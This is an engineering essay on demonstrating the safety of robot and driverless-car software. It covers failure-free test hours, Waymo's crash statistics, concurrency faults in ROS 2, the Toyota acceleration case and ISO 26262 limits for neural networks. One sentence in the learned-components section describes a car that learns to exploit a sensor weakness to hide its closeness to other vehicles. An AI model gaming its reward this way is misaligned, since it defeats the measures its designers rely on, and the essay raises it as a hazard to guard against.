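A thousand such robots running continuously would reach the 30 million hours for SIL 3 in 3.4 years. At 4,000 hours a year each, they would need 7.5 years for SIL 3 and nine months for SIL 2, the level of the stop function. A separate SIL 2 claim for the software would take slightly longer, because hardware failures account for 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the 10⁻⁶ failures per hour that SIL 2 allows. Showing that the software stays within the remaining 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ would take 3.5 million hours.

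For functions that act on demand, the same arithmetic applies to demands instead of hours. Claiming a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence requires 46,000 demands without a failure, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000). Engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

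Software that meets its failure-rate limit can still fail the test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of running for 3/λ hours without a failure, and even at a tenth of the limit the chance is 74%. One failure raises the required test time to 4.7/λ hours, provided nobody changes the software in response.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, if an assessor starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, software that has run for some period without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. A fleet that has run for a year without a failure would then have an even chance of a failure in the next year.

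### What aircraft-level claims would take

Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. That corresponds to an average of 10 billion hours between failures. They calculated how long testers would wait for the first one:

| Systems on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
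| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is too little for good statistics, and budgets rarely allow more than ten systems on test.

Reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the falling failure rate as developers fix faults and then extrapolate it, can still require impractically long testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend to the aircraft requirement, assuming ten inputs a second. The program would need 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues perfectly, which favors the method.

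Debugging has diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them achieves less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure when 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times when 130 had. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

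Testing faster than real time helps only if the system handles inputs infrequently in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, one that handles an input an hour needs 32 years, and one that handles an input a month needs 16 days. Flight control software has to process about ten inputs a second or more, a rate its developers can't change. Butler and Finelli add that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking each answer also takes time.

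### When past hours count

The 3/λ rule is easy to apply to a supplier's records. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) reports assessors' accounts of many developers who want to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL. Usually these developers can't, because their software doesn't meet the rule's conditions.

One condition is that future inputs follow the same distribution as those in the records. Ladkin gives the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The combination never occurs in the operating records, but it occasionally occurs in the new application, and the safety function stops working each time. The two sets of inputs are otherwise identical. The environment matters too. One developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but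 when they switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

The records must also include every failure, even a missed stop in an empty aisle. The robot's maker could catch such failures by logging every scanner message and comparing the robot's decisions with those of a trusted reference program.

Finally, the chance of failure must not depend on what the software did earlier. Ladkin considers a client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on a real-time operating system with 100 million failure-free hours, over three times what 95% confidence requires. An operating system accumulates internal state as it runs, so its chance of failing can go from close to zero just after start-up to 100% a few microseconds before an inevitable crash. The client could instead treat each run, from start-up to shutdown, as a single trial, but the input would then be everything the system received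 during the run, including the timing, and such a sequence will hardly ever occur twice. The starting state may also vary. Linux, for example, deliberately leaves some memory uncleared to help it generate random numbers.

Ladkin's conclusion that the same sequences would have to recur in future use is too strict. Two samples can come from the same distribution without sharing any items, just as two opinion polls can produce similar results from different people. But the client would still have to show that the distribution is the same, which looks nearly impossible when the old and new systems run different applications. Yet an annex to IEC 61508-7 calls the statistical approach particularly appropriate for operating systems.

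Small protective functions fit the conditions much better. Some nuclear protection systems react to a short series of measurements and then return to a fixed initial state, so one use cannot affect the next. The robot's stop decision is similar, because it depends only on the current scanner message and the one before.

### Driverless cars: injuries and deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles.

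Ten years later, one company has almost covered the first of those distances. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
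| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Even allowing for luck, so few crashes would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 0.03 per million miles. The result has also been stable. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier study found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles.

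Waymo does these comparisons itself, but it publishes its data and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The weakest part of the comparisons is probably the adjustment for the 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Waymo said in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. Without the adjustment, that number would be closer to 510 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large.

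The comparison also excludes motorways, and the cities involved get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveat that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so its count omits the 40-minute delay that a stalled car caused an ambulance in San Francisco.

Even with no deaths, 271 million miles is barely enough to support a claim about the death rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American road death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so the 3/λ rule requires 210 to 270 million miles without a death. A single death would raise this to 340 to 430 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant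 result.

A fleet that seldom injures anyone seriously probably also seldom kills anyone in the ordinary ways, but a low injury rate doesn't rule out rare software faults that kill without causing minor crashes first. A fault that killed someone every 500 million miles on average would have a 58% chance of not having shown up yet, although it alone would cause deaths at almost a fifth of the human rate.

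### Ways to need fewer hours

The simplest way to reduce the testing needed is to claim less reliability. At Sizewell B, the software was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only 10⁻³, and a review of the rest of the plant showed that this was enough. People often credit Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can demonstrate. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) denies that they set one, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can afford to collect.

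An assessor can also take into account what is known before the test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe that more evidence should raise confidence in a claim but will rarely remove all doubt. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor calculate with this doubt by stating only a few beliefs and making the least favourable assumptions about the rest.

Suppose reviews and proofs have made an assessor 90% sure that the robot's stop software has no dangerous fault. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the failure rate is just above the claimed limit λ, because a higher rate would show up sooner. After T hours without a failure, confidence in the claim is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1e^(−λT)). This reaches 95% after 0.75/λ hours, which for SIL 2 is 750,000 hours instead of 3 million. An assessor who started out only 50% sure would still need almost 3 million hours,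 and one who was already 95% sure would need no test.

Most of the saving therefore comes from the initial belief, which itself needs justification. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much support a development method's record can provide. If the method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give the assessor's 90%, but someone would first have to establish that all eight earlier programs had no dangerous faults.

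Simulation can accumulate test hours much faster than robots can. If the stop decision takes a microsecond on a desktop processor and runs every 20 ms in service, one processor core can simulate 3 million hours in about six days. Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible since 1993, but point out that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the program that judges whether each result is correct. The robot's simulation would also miss delays on the real controller.

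Importance sampling saves more by making dangerous situations more frequent in the simulation than in service, then scaling the results to the real frequency. Suppose someone steps out from behind a rack, close to a given robot, once in 1,000 hours. A claimed rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour then allows at most one collision in 10,000 such cases. Showing this takes 30,000 simulated cases without a collision, or three and a half days at ten seconds each. If people step out once in 100 hours instead, the true rate could be ten times the claimed one. The method also misses dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

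Waymo's simulation of past fatal crashes has the same limitation. The company reconstructed crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that now cause fatal crashes, but it doesn't show that the software makes no new ones.

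If the safety claim depends only on the robot's monitor, the maker can test the monitor alone. The monitor still needs the full 3/λ hours of testing, but its program is small, meets Ladkin's conditions more easily, and can stay the same when the planner changes. The maker should check that a new planner does not change the monitor's inputs much. If the planner starts to take corners faster, for example, those inputs will include situations that were rare in the earlier test hours.

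Littlewood shows how to bound the chance that a complex channel and a simple one both fail, when the simple one may be perfect. The bound is the complex channel's failure probability times the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, which engineers can try to estimate. It holds if the complex channel's failure is independent of the simple channel's imperfection. Suppose a robot has a planner as its complex channel and a monitor as its simple one, and 20 people an hour step in front of it. SIL 2 then allows one missed stop in 20 million encounters. If there is a 1% chance that the monitor has a dangerous fault, the planner may fail once in 200,000 encounters. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 600,000 encounters without a failure, or 30,000 hours of testing instead of the 3 million needed without the monitor.

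Littlewood considers this kind of independence more plausible than the assumption that two programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted. But it is still an assumption. For example, a crowded aisle with odd reflections might both confuse the planner and trigger the monitor's one fault.

### What a software update does to the hours

A software fix can introduce a new fault, and the program's earlier record doesn't limit how bad that fault might be. Littlewood therefore recommends treating the program after a fix as a new one and counting only the hours since. Suppose the maker of a thousand warehouse robots updates their stop software every three months. Each version collects a million hours, which supports a claim that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is enough for SIL 1 but not for SIL 2, however many years the fleet has been running.

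Restarting the count after every change is harsh when only the colour of a warning light has changed. The maker can argue that the stop function is unaffected and keep the hours already counted. The claim then depends on that argument as well as on the statistics, and is only as strong as the separation between the changed code and the rest.

Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases, because dividing them would weaken the statistics, and it assesses each new release separately before use. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts three software versions over roughly 116 million Waymo miles between June 2025 and April 2026, an average of 39 million each. A version needs about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it is no worse than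 the human benchmark. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported just over 220 million total miles at the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 17 million a month by the summer. At that pace, a new version could collect 14 million miles in under a month. A claim about deaths might need about 270 million miles, which would take 16 months, and Waymo would probably have replaced the version by then.

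## Controlling timing and interference in concurrent robot software

Test hours support a claim about the warehouse robot only if its software behaves in service as it did in the tests. Concurrent software often does not, because its parts run at the same time on several processor cores, or take turns on one, and the result can depend on which part finishes first.

Each part runs as a thread, a sequence of steps that the operating system can pause to let another thread run. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 orders. A third such thread raises the number to about 5.6 × 10¹². At a thousand tests a second, trying every order for just one set of inputs would take three minutes with two threads and 176 years with three.

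Repeating a test many times is of limited help because threads are more likely to run in some orders than others, and the same few orders tend to recur on a test bench. A processor that slows down when hot can then cause an order that no test produced to occur often. Full MC/DC coverage does not protect against this, since it does not measure the order in which threads ran. Adding a line of code that prints the time to help find the fault can hide it, because the extra line changes the timing.

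Four kinds of fault are typical:

| Fault | Meaning | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Data race | Threads use the same memory without coordination, and at least one changes it | The planner reads a person's position when the detector has updated only one of its two coordinates |
| Deadlock | Threads wait for each other forever | The planner holds the map and waits for the robot's position, while the localiser holds the position and waits for the map |
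| Priority inversion | An urgent thread waits for a less urgent one | The stop task needs data that the logger has locked, but video compression keeps the logger from running |
| Missed deadline | A correct result arrives too late | The stop command takes 180 ms instead of 100 ms, and the robot travels another 12 cm |

A lock, which only one thread can hold at a time, prevents data races but makes deadlock and priority inversion possible. Designers can avoid deadlock by having every thread take its locks in the same order. If a low-priority logger holds a lock that the stop task needs, they can limit priority inversion by raising the logger to the stop task's priority until it releases the lock.

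Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, examined 121 bugs in how the parts of a robot interact, from ten open-source ROS projects. Poor synchronisation caused 12 of them, and misuse of the executor, which decides when each piece of code runs, caused 11. In one synchronisation bug, a localisation program crashed because it deleted its old map when a new one arrived, while code processing a laser scan still needed the old one. In one executor bug, a piece of code waited for a reply, but the settings kept the code that handled the reply from running until the first piece had finished.

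These 23 bugs make up 19% of the sample. That figure probably understates the problem, because the study left out bugs that had no fix or that the researchers could not fully understand, and timing faults are especially hard to reproduce.

### How ROS 2 decides what to run next

ROS 2, the current generation of ROS, divides a robot's software into nodes, such as a detector and a planner. Nodes exchange messages through named channels called topics. Each node consists of callbacks, which are functions that run when a message arrives or a timer expires.

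The default executor collects the callbacks that are ready, runs each of them to the end, and only then checks for new ones. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) notes that even a high-priority task may therefore wait a long time. Suppose a scanner message arrives just after the robot's computer starts a batch of callbacks: a 60 ms map update, a 50 ms route calculation and 30 ms of logging. The message waits 140 ms, during which the robot travels 21 cm. The default executor also has no priority setting for individual callbacks, according to the Autoware Foundation's *Comparison of Real-Time Performance with Other ROS 2 Executors*.

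ROS 2's official documentation, *Executors*, calls the standard executors unsuitable for real-time applications. A newer executor handles events in order of arrival and uses 10% to 15% less processor time, but its queue can grow without limit if the computer is overloaded. Sources differ on whether the standard executor still runs timers before messages. The documentation says that an earlier release removed this priority, while a November 2026 paper says that timers still run first. To find out which order applies, an engineer has to read the code of the installed version.

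*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the same inputs can produce different behaviour. A detector looks for objects in camera images, and every 20 ms a planner computes a command from the latest result. At 40 ms, the planner uses the result from image 3 if the detector has finished processing it, and the result from image 2 if the detector took slightly longer. If a person first appears in image 3, the robot reacts one planning cycle later in the second case. If the command based on image 2 causes a fault, the fault may not recur when someone repeats the test.

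*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces such differences to three causes: callbacks run in the order in which messages arrive, data takes a varying time to pass through the nodes, and timers start whenever their nodes finish starting up. If a scanner node and a planner node each run every 100 ms, restarting the robot can change the wait between them by almost 100 ms, or 15 cm of travel. This effect is easy to overlook because the wait then stays about the same until the next restart. A tester could measure a short reaction time all day and a long one after restarting the robot the next morning.

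Changes in processing order can also be dangerous. An earlier study of the open-source driving software Autoware.Auto, described by Teper and colleagues, found that a car told to stop and reverse might process the reverse command before it had stopped.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262-6 divides interference between software elements into three groups: memory, timing and execution, and the exchange of information. On the robot, a logger might write past the end of its own data and overwrite the stop distance. Video compression might take the processor time that the stop task needs. A failing program might keep resending an old message that the field ahead is clear.

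IEC 61508-3 has an advisory annex, Annex F, on keeping software elements on one computer from interfering with each other. In IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition, it has separate sections on spatial independence, which concerns memory, and temporal independence, which concerns time. The standard's technique tables also restrict designs whose timing is hard to predict. These entries are from the 2010 edition:

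| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic program with a guaranteed maximum time | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Time-triggered architecture | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Event-driven program with a guaranteed maximum response time | R | HR | HR | – |
| Fixed allocation of resources | – | R | HR | HR |
| Limited use of interrupts | R | R | HR | HR |
| Limited use of recursion | – | R | HR | HR |
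| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

The first three entries are alternatives. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor suspend its current work to handle something else, and it can arrive between almost any two steps. In recursion, a function calls itself, directly or through other functions, which makes its running time and memory use hard to bound. Standard ROS 2 fits none of the first three entries because it has no guaranteed maximum response time. According to ROS 2's design documentation, usable bounds on the delay of each callback are difficult to find.

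### Partitions and shared chips

The simplest way to prevent interference is to put the stop function on a separate computer, as in the monitor designs described earlier. If it has to share a computer with other programs, partitioning gives each program its own memory and processor time. Hardware blocks programs from writing outside their permitted memory. The operating system might reserve 5 ms of every 20 ms for the stop task, which then gets its time even if every other program is stuck in a loop. Adding a counter, a time stamp and a checksum to each message lets the receiver detect messages that are missing, repeated, late or corrupted.

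Suppliers sell operating systems that provide such partitions and are certified to SIL 3 or ASIL D. They also sell hypervisors, which run several operating systems on one chip, so Linux and ROS 2 can run beside a small safety system. A certificate applies only to particular processors and under the conditions in the safety manual. A robot maker who adds a camera driver with unrestricted access to memory needs a separate safety argument for that driver.

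Partitions work less well on multicore chips, because the cores usually share a path to memory and part of the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. A vision program on one core can push the stop task's data out of the cache and slow its access to memory without breaking any rule about memory or time windows. The robot's stop command takes up to 95 ms if the scanner loses a message, and the limit is 100 ms. If contention on the chip added 6 ms to the stop task's running time, the design would exceed that limit even with the stop software unchanged.

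Designers can reserve part of the cache for the stop task, limit each core's memory traffic, or leave some cores idle. They can also measure how long the stop task takes while programs on the other cores load the memory as heavily as possible. But a measurement covers only the access patterns the testers thought of, and chip makers don't always publish enough detail to work out the worst one.

### Bounding how long the software takes

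To show that a task meets its deadline, engineers need its worst-case execution time. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, explain that the longest measured time is at most the true worst case, while a sound static analysis, which calculates the time from models of the code and processor, gives a figure above it. On modern processors, the calculated figure can be much higher than the measured one, so engineers who rely on measurement add a safety margin, and those who rely on analysis often have to buy a faster processor. The analysis can still be wrong, for example if the processor's manual misstates how long a memory access takes.

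A NASA team ran into these limits in 2010, when it examined the engine software of the 2005 Toyota Camry. According to its report, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the analysis tool needed manual help with every function the team selected and could not analyse one recursive function at all. For the functions it could analyse, the worst-case execution time was always less than 10% of the time available. But the tool analysed only one task at a time, and ten functions that each take 100 microseconds together fill a one-millisecond cycle.

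The team also fitted a normal distribution to measured waiting times for tasks that had to run every 4 ms. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, the fitted distribution gave a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷⁵ for a wait of at least 4 ms. That figure is extrapolated far beyond any data, so it is not evidence about a rare software state that the measurements missed.

A simple test can show whether several tasks will fit together. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, explains that n periodic tasks will meet their deadlines if they use no more than n(2^(1/n) − 1) of the processor's time in total. The tasks with the shortest periods must have the highest priorities, and no task may wait for another. The limit is 78% for three tasks and approaches 69.3% for a large number:

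| Task | Period | Worst case | Processor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 ms | 4 ms | 20% |
| Localisation | 50 ms | 15 ms | 30% |
| Planning | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |

These tasks use 75% and pass. If a logger takes another 10%, the limit for four tasks is 76% and the set no longer passes. It may still meet every deadline, because the test is stricter than necessary for most sets of tasks. Toyota's processor was more than 80% busy at 5,000 revolutions per minute, so Toyota needed a more detailed analysis. Koopman concludes that the processor would miss deadlines even with the best priorities, but that does not follow from the limit alone, and NASA's team observed no missed deadlines.

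Time-triggered scheduling is easier to check because a fixed table determines when each task starts. If each task also finishes before the next begins, there is only one order to test. But processor time goes unused when a task finishes early, an event that arrives just after its slot waits a full cycle, and adding a task can mean rebuilding the table.

Burns and Littlewood combine the two approaches by pairing a complex event-driven channel with a simple time-triggered one. They use Littlewood's bound, described earlier, to limit how often both would miss the same deadline. If the complex channel misses a deadline every 1,000 hours and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, both would miss the same deadline at most once in 100,000 hours. Engineers measure the timing of the complex channel and analyse that of the simple one statically, and Burns and Littlewood argue that such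 different evidence makes doubts about the two channels independent. Both channels would still fail if the deadline itself was too late to be safe.

### Making ROS 2 repeatable

Huang and colleagues make a ROS 2 application repeatable by fixing when its components communicate:

1. A component reads its inputs at a fixed instant.
2. It computes whenever the processor is available.
3. It writes its result after a fixed delay, even if it finished earlier, and the message takes a fixed time to arrive.
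4. If it has nothing to report, it sends an empty message, so the components that receive it stay on schedule.

In their example, the detector reads image 2 at 30 ms and writes its result at 55 ms. The result arrives at 59 ms, and the planner uses it at 60 ms in every run. Without the scheme, the planner could have used image 2 at 40 ms, so the scheme adds 20 ms of delay, in which the warehouse robot travels 3 cm. AUTOSAR, a set of software standards for cars, already supports the same rule.

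Fixed instants also make tests faster, because a simulator can determine in advance which computations depend on each other and run the rest in parallel. On 256 cores, Huang and colleagues simulated ten seconds of driving by 64 vehicles in one second instead of 228. They demonstrated the scheme only in a simulator, and it does not yet support a node with several publishers on the same topic or an application whose structure changes while it runs. On a real robot, each fixed delay has to be longer than the component's worst-case execution time, including any interference from other cores.

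Teper and colleagues use Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating concurrent programs. Their tool reads the source code of a ROS 2 application and generates a Lingua Franca program with the same connections. Each event gets a logical time stamp, and developers can add a fixed delay to each connection. When the robot runs, the program calls the original callbacks in the order of their time stamps, and a fixed rule breaks ties within a node.

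They tested this on a benchmark with 24 nodes modelled on driving software. They ran it 20 times for a minute under each system, and measured the delay from laser scan to control command:

| | Default ROS 2 | Lingua Franca |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of callbacks whose order shifted noticeably between runs | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Average delay after start-up, depending on the run | 2.8 to 87.4 ms | 100.8 to 100.9 ms |
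| Longest delay after start-up | 101.8 ms | 102.1 ms |
| Longest delay including start-up | 1,455 ms | 102.1 ms |

A stopping distance has to allow for the longest delay, which was almost the same even though the average was higher. Most of the 100 ms arises because two timers with the same period fire together, so each scan arrives just too late for the planner and waits for the next cycle. Starting the second timer slightly later would probably remove much of the delay.

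In a smaller experiment, data took two parallel paths with random running times of up to 10 ms each. As the researchers increased the fixed delay from 0 to 25 ms, the median total time rose from about 10 to 27 ms. With delays of 20 ms or more, the variation almost disappeared. If a designer chooses a shorter delay, some messages will arrive late, but Lingua Franca can detect them and trigger a response, such as stopping the robot.

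The tool rejects applications in which several publishers share a topic, callbacks block while they wait for a reply, or nodes appear and disappear during operation, so many existing robots would need some redesign. The software may still be wrong. For example, a planner that ignores people on ladders will do so in every run, so a single test with a person on a ladder is enough to reveal the fault.

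### Model checking and verified kernels

A model checker can cover far more execution orders than testing can, because many orders lead to the same state, which it needs to explore only once. Two threads of ten steps each have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, three have 1,331, and ten have about 26 billion. The state also includes data, and a single shared byte can multiply these counts by 256. Engineers therefore check a simplified model, and the result applies to the code only as far as the model matches it.

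NASA's team used the Spin model checker on parts of Toyota's throttle software. It found several potential problems, but all required delays that the team considered unrealistic, and none would have caused unintended acceleration. Whether a delay is realistic depends on the timing of all the tasks together, which the team's timing tool could not analyse.

Proof can go further for small programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the C code of seL4 matches its specification. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and processor time. Later proofs showed that, if correctly configured, it prevents one program from changing another's memory without permission. The original proof covers a single core and assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and some low-level code work correctly. Such a kernel could keep the robot's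 logger from overwriting the stop distance, but these proofs don't establish that the distance is right or that the stop task finishes in time.

### The Toyota investigations

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between accelerator pedal and throttle with sensors, software and a motor. After years of complaints about cars that sped up by themselves, NHTSA asked NASA in 2010 whether weaknesses in this system could realistically be the cause. NASA found no cause in the software. The U.S. transportation secretary went further and said there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

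The software came under scrutiny again in a lawsuit over a fatal 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma. Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* presents the findings of a team that studied Toyota's code for about 18 months. Barr and Koopman testified for the plaintiffs.

Barr and NASA disagreed about what happens when a task dies, meaning that the operating system stops running it while the others continue. NASA's report said that deadlocks and tasks starved of processor time would eventually cause the watchdog to trigger a reset. A reset takes about a tenth of a second, and the driver would not notice it. Barr found that the watchdog detected the death of only one of the 24 tasks. Each of 15 others died undetected in at least one vehicle test. When any of the remaining eight died, other safeguards stalled the engine or cut its power, in some cases only after the driver moved a pedal.

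The two sides disagree partly because they consider different faults. NASA's argument holds for overload, because tasks fall behind, a queue fills up, and the operating system lets the watchdog expire. But a dead task reduces the load, as Koopman points out. According to Barr, a routine triggered by a hardware timer kept restarting the watchdog whether or not the tasks were still running, and the software discarded most of the operating system's error codes.

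One task, called Task X in the court documents, calculated the throttle angle and contained most of the fail-safes. In a vehicle test, this task died while the cruise control was set to 68 mph (109 km/h). The car accelerated past 90 mph (145 km/h), and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. If the driver was already braking when the task died, one remaining check responded only after the driver had completely released the brake.

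NASA had also received wrong information. Toyota had said that the main processor's memory had error correction, but in the 2005 model it had none. Toyota had also calculated that the software used 41% of the stack, a memory area for temporary data. Barr's figure was 94%, not counting recursion. It was higher because Toyota's analysis had missed some function calls and the memory needed to switch between tasks. The operating system kept data it needed right next to the stack, so an overflow could have killed a task.

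Toyota blamed driver error for the crash, and its expert testified that no realistic fault could explain it. Barr could not identify the exact defect and said restarting the car erased the evidence. In October 2013, the jury awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, but still disputed that the system was flawed. Toyota's $1.2 billion fine in 2014 concerned floor mats and sticking pedals, not software.

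The vehicle tests show what happens after a task dies, but they don't establish that one died on the road, so the cause of the crash remains uncertain. The criticism of the watchdog is stronger because it doesn't depend on what caused the crash. Barr notes that 24 tasks can die in more than 16 million combinations, too many to test one by one, but a better watchdog could work without distinguishing them.

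In the warehouse robot, each task can set its own flag every time it completes a cycle. A short routine restarts the watchdog only if all the flags are set, and then clears them. If the stop task fails, the robot travels at most 7.5 cm before the watchdog expires after 50 ms and the robot starts to react. Slower tasks need flags with longer limits. The watchdog would still miss a task that sets its flag on time but computes the wrong speed.

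## Making a case for learned components

The warehouse robot's person detector may meet every deadline and still give the wrong answer many times an hour. The detector is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the program's answers match the labels on a large set of photographs. An assessor can trace the robot's stop decision from requirement SR-12 to 30 lines of C. The detector's requirement is "detect people", but no document between that requirement and the numbers defines what a person looks like.

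Developers following IEC 61508 or ISO 26262 have to check each step of the design against the one before, so they need the specification that learned components lack. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian, because people learn such categories partly from examples. They suggest that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable".

A training set is a poor substitute for a specification, which also covers cases that nobody has seen. A set of 100,000 photographs covers only 100,000 cases, and the most dangerous cases, such as a person lying under a tarpaulin, tend to be the rarest. Partial specifications can help. In one of Salay and colleagues' examples, software rejects any "pedestrian" taller than 9 feet (2.7 m). This rule prevents some needless stops but doesn't help detect a person the network has missed.

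### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

Salay and colleagues identified five areas in which learned components conflict with ISO 26262 or need something extra:

| Area | Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | People trust the function too much, or training rewards dangerous behaviour | Broaden the definition of a hazard |
| Faults | Mistakes can lie in the training data, the network's layout or the learning algorithm | Require tools that look for such faults |
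| Training sets | Examples replace the specification | Specify the data, measure its coverage and add fault tolerance |
| Extent of use | One network can replace the whole software architecture | Use learning only for individual components |
| Techniques | Many apply only to written code | Require the purpose of a technique, not its details |

With a bad reward, for example, a car that loses points for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is.

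ISO 26262-6 lists 34 techniques for individual software units. Roughly 14 of them, about 40%, do not apply to a neural network. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a network. The other 20 or so apply directly or after some adaptation. Testing with extreme input values works as before, because the tester does not need to know how the component works inside. A walk-through, in which reviewers follow the program's logic, needs adapting. Most of the highly recommended techniques that apply unchanged are for the lower ASILs.

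Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, calculated how much each obstacle costs. They weighted the methods by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends them:

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot understand the model | 26% | 97% |

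The person detector has both problems, so it can keep at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods.

The current edition of ISO 26262 came out after the first of these studies but does not mention deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). ISO has put its guidance on AI in separate documents.

### From errors per frame to failures per hour

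*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, notes that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, which is too low for the failure rates that SILs require. Accuracy is measured per prediction and these failure rates per hour, so comparing them requires a conversion. A robot's detector that is right on 99.9% of frames and processes ten frames a second would make 36 errors an hour. That is 360 million times the 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour allowed at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

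This comparison is too harsh, because a missed frame is dangerous only if someone is in the way and the robot does not recover in time. Tracking software can bridge a short gap using earlier frames. Suppose the robot could hit someone only if the detector misses that person in four consecutive frames. If misses were independent, this would happen 36 × 0.001³, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, times an hour even with someone always in view, which meets the target.

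But a tenth of a second later, the person is wearing the same clothes and standing in the same posture and light. Suppose that after one miss, the chance of another is 90%. The 36 misses then come in about 3.6 runs averaging ten frames each, and 73% of these runs last at least four frames. The detector therefore loses someone for long enough to matter 2.6 times an hour. If people are in view for only 100 seconds of each hour, this still happens about once every 14 hours.

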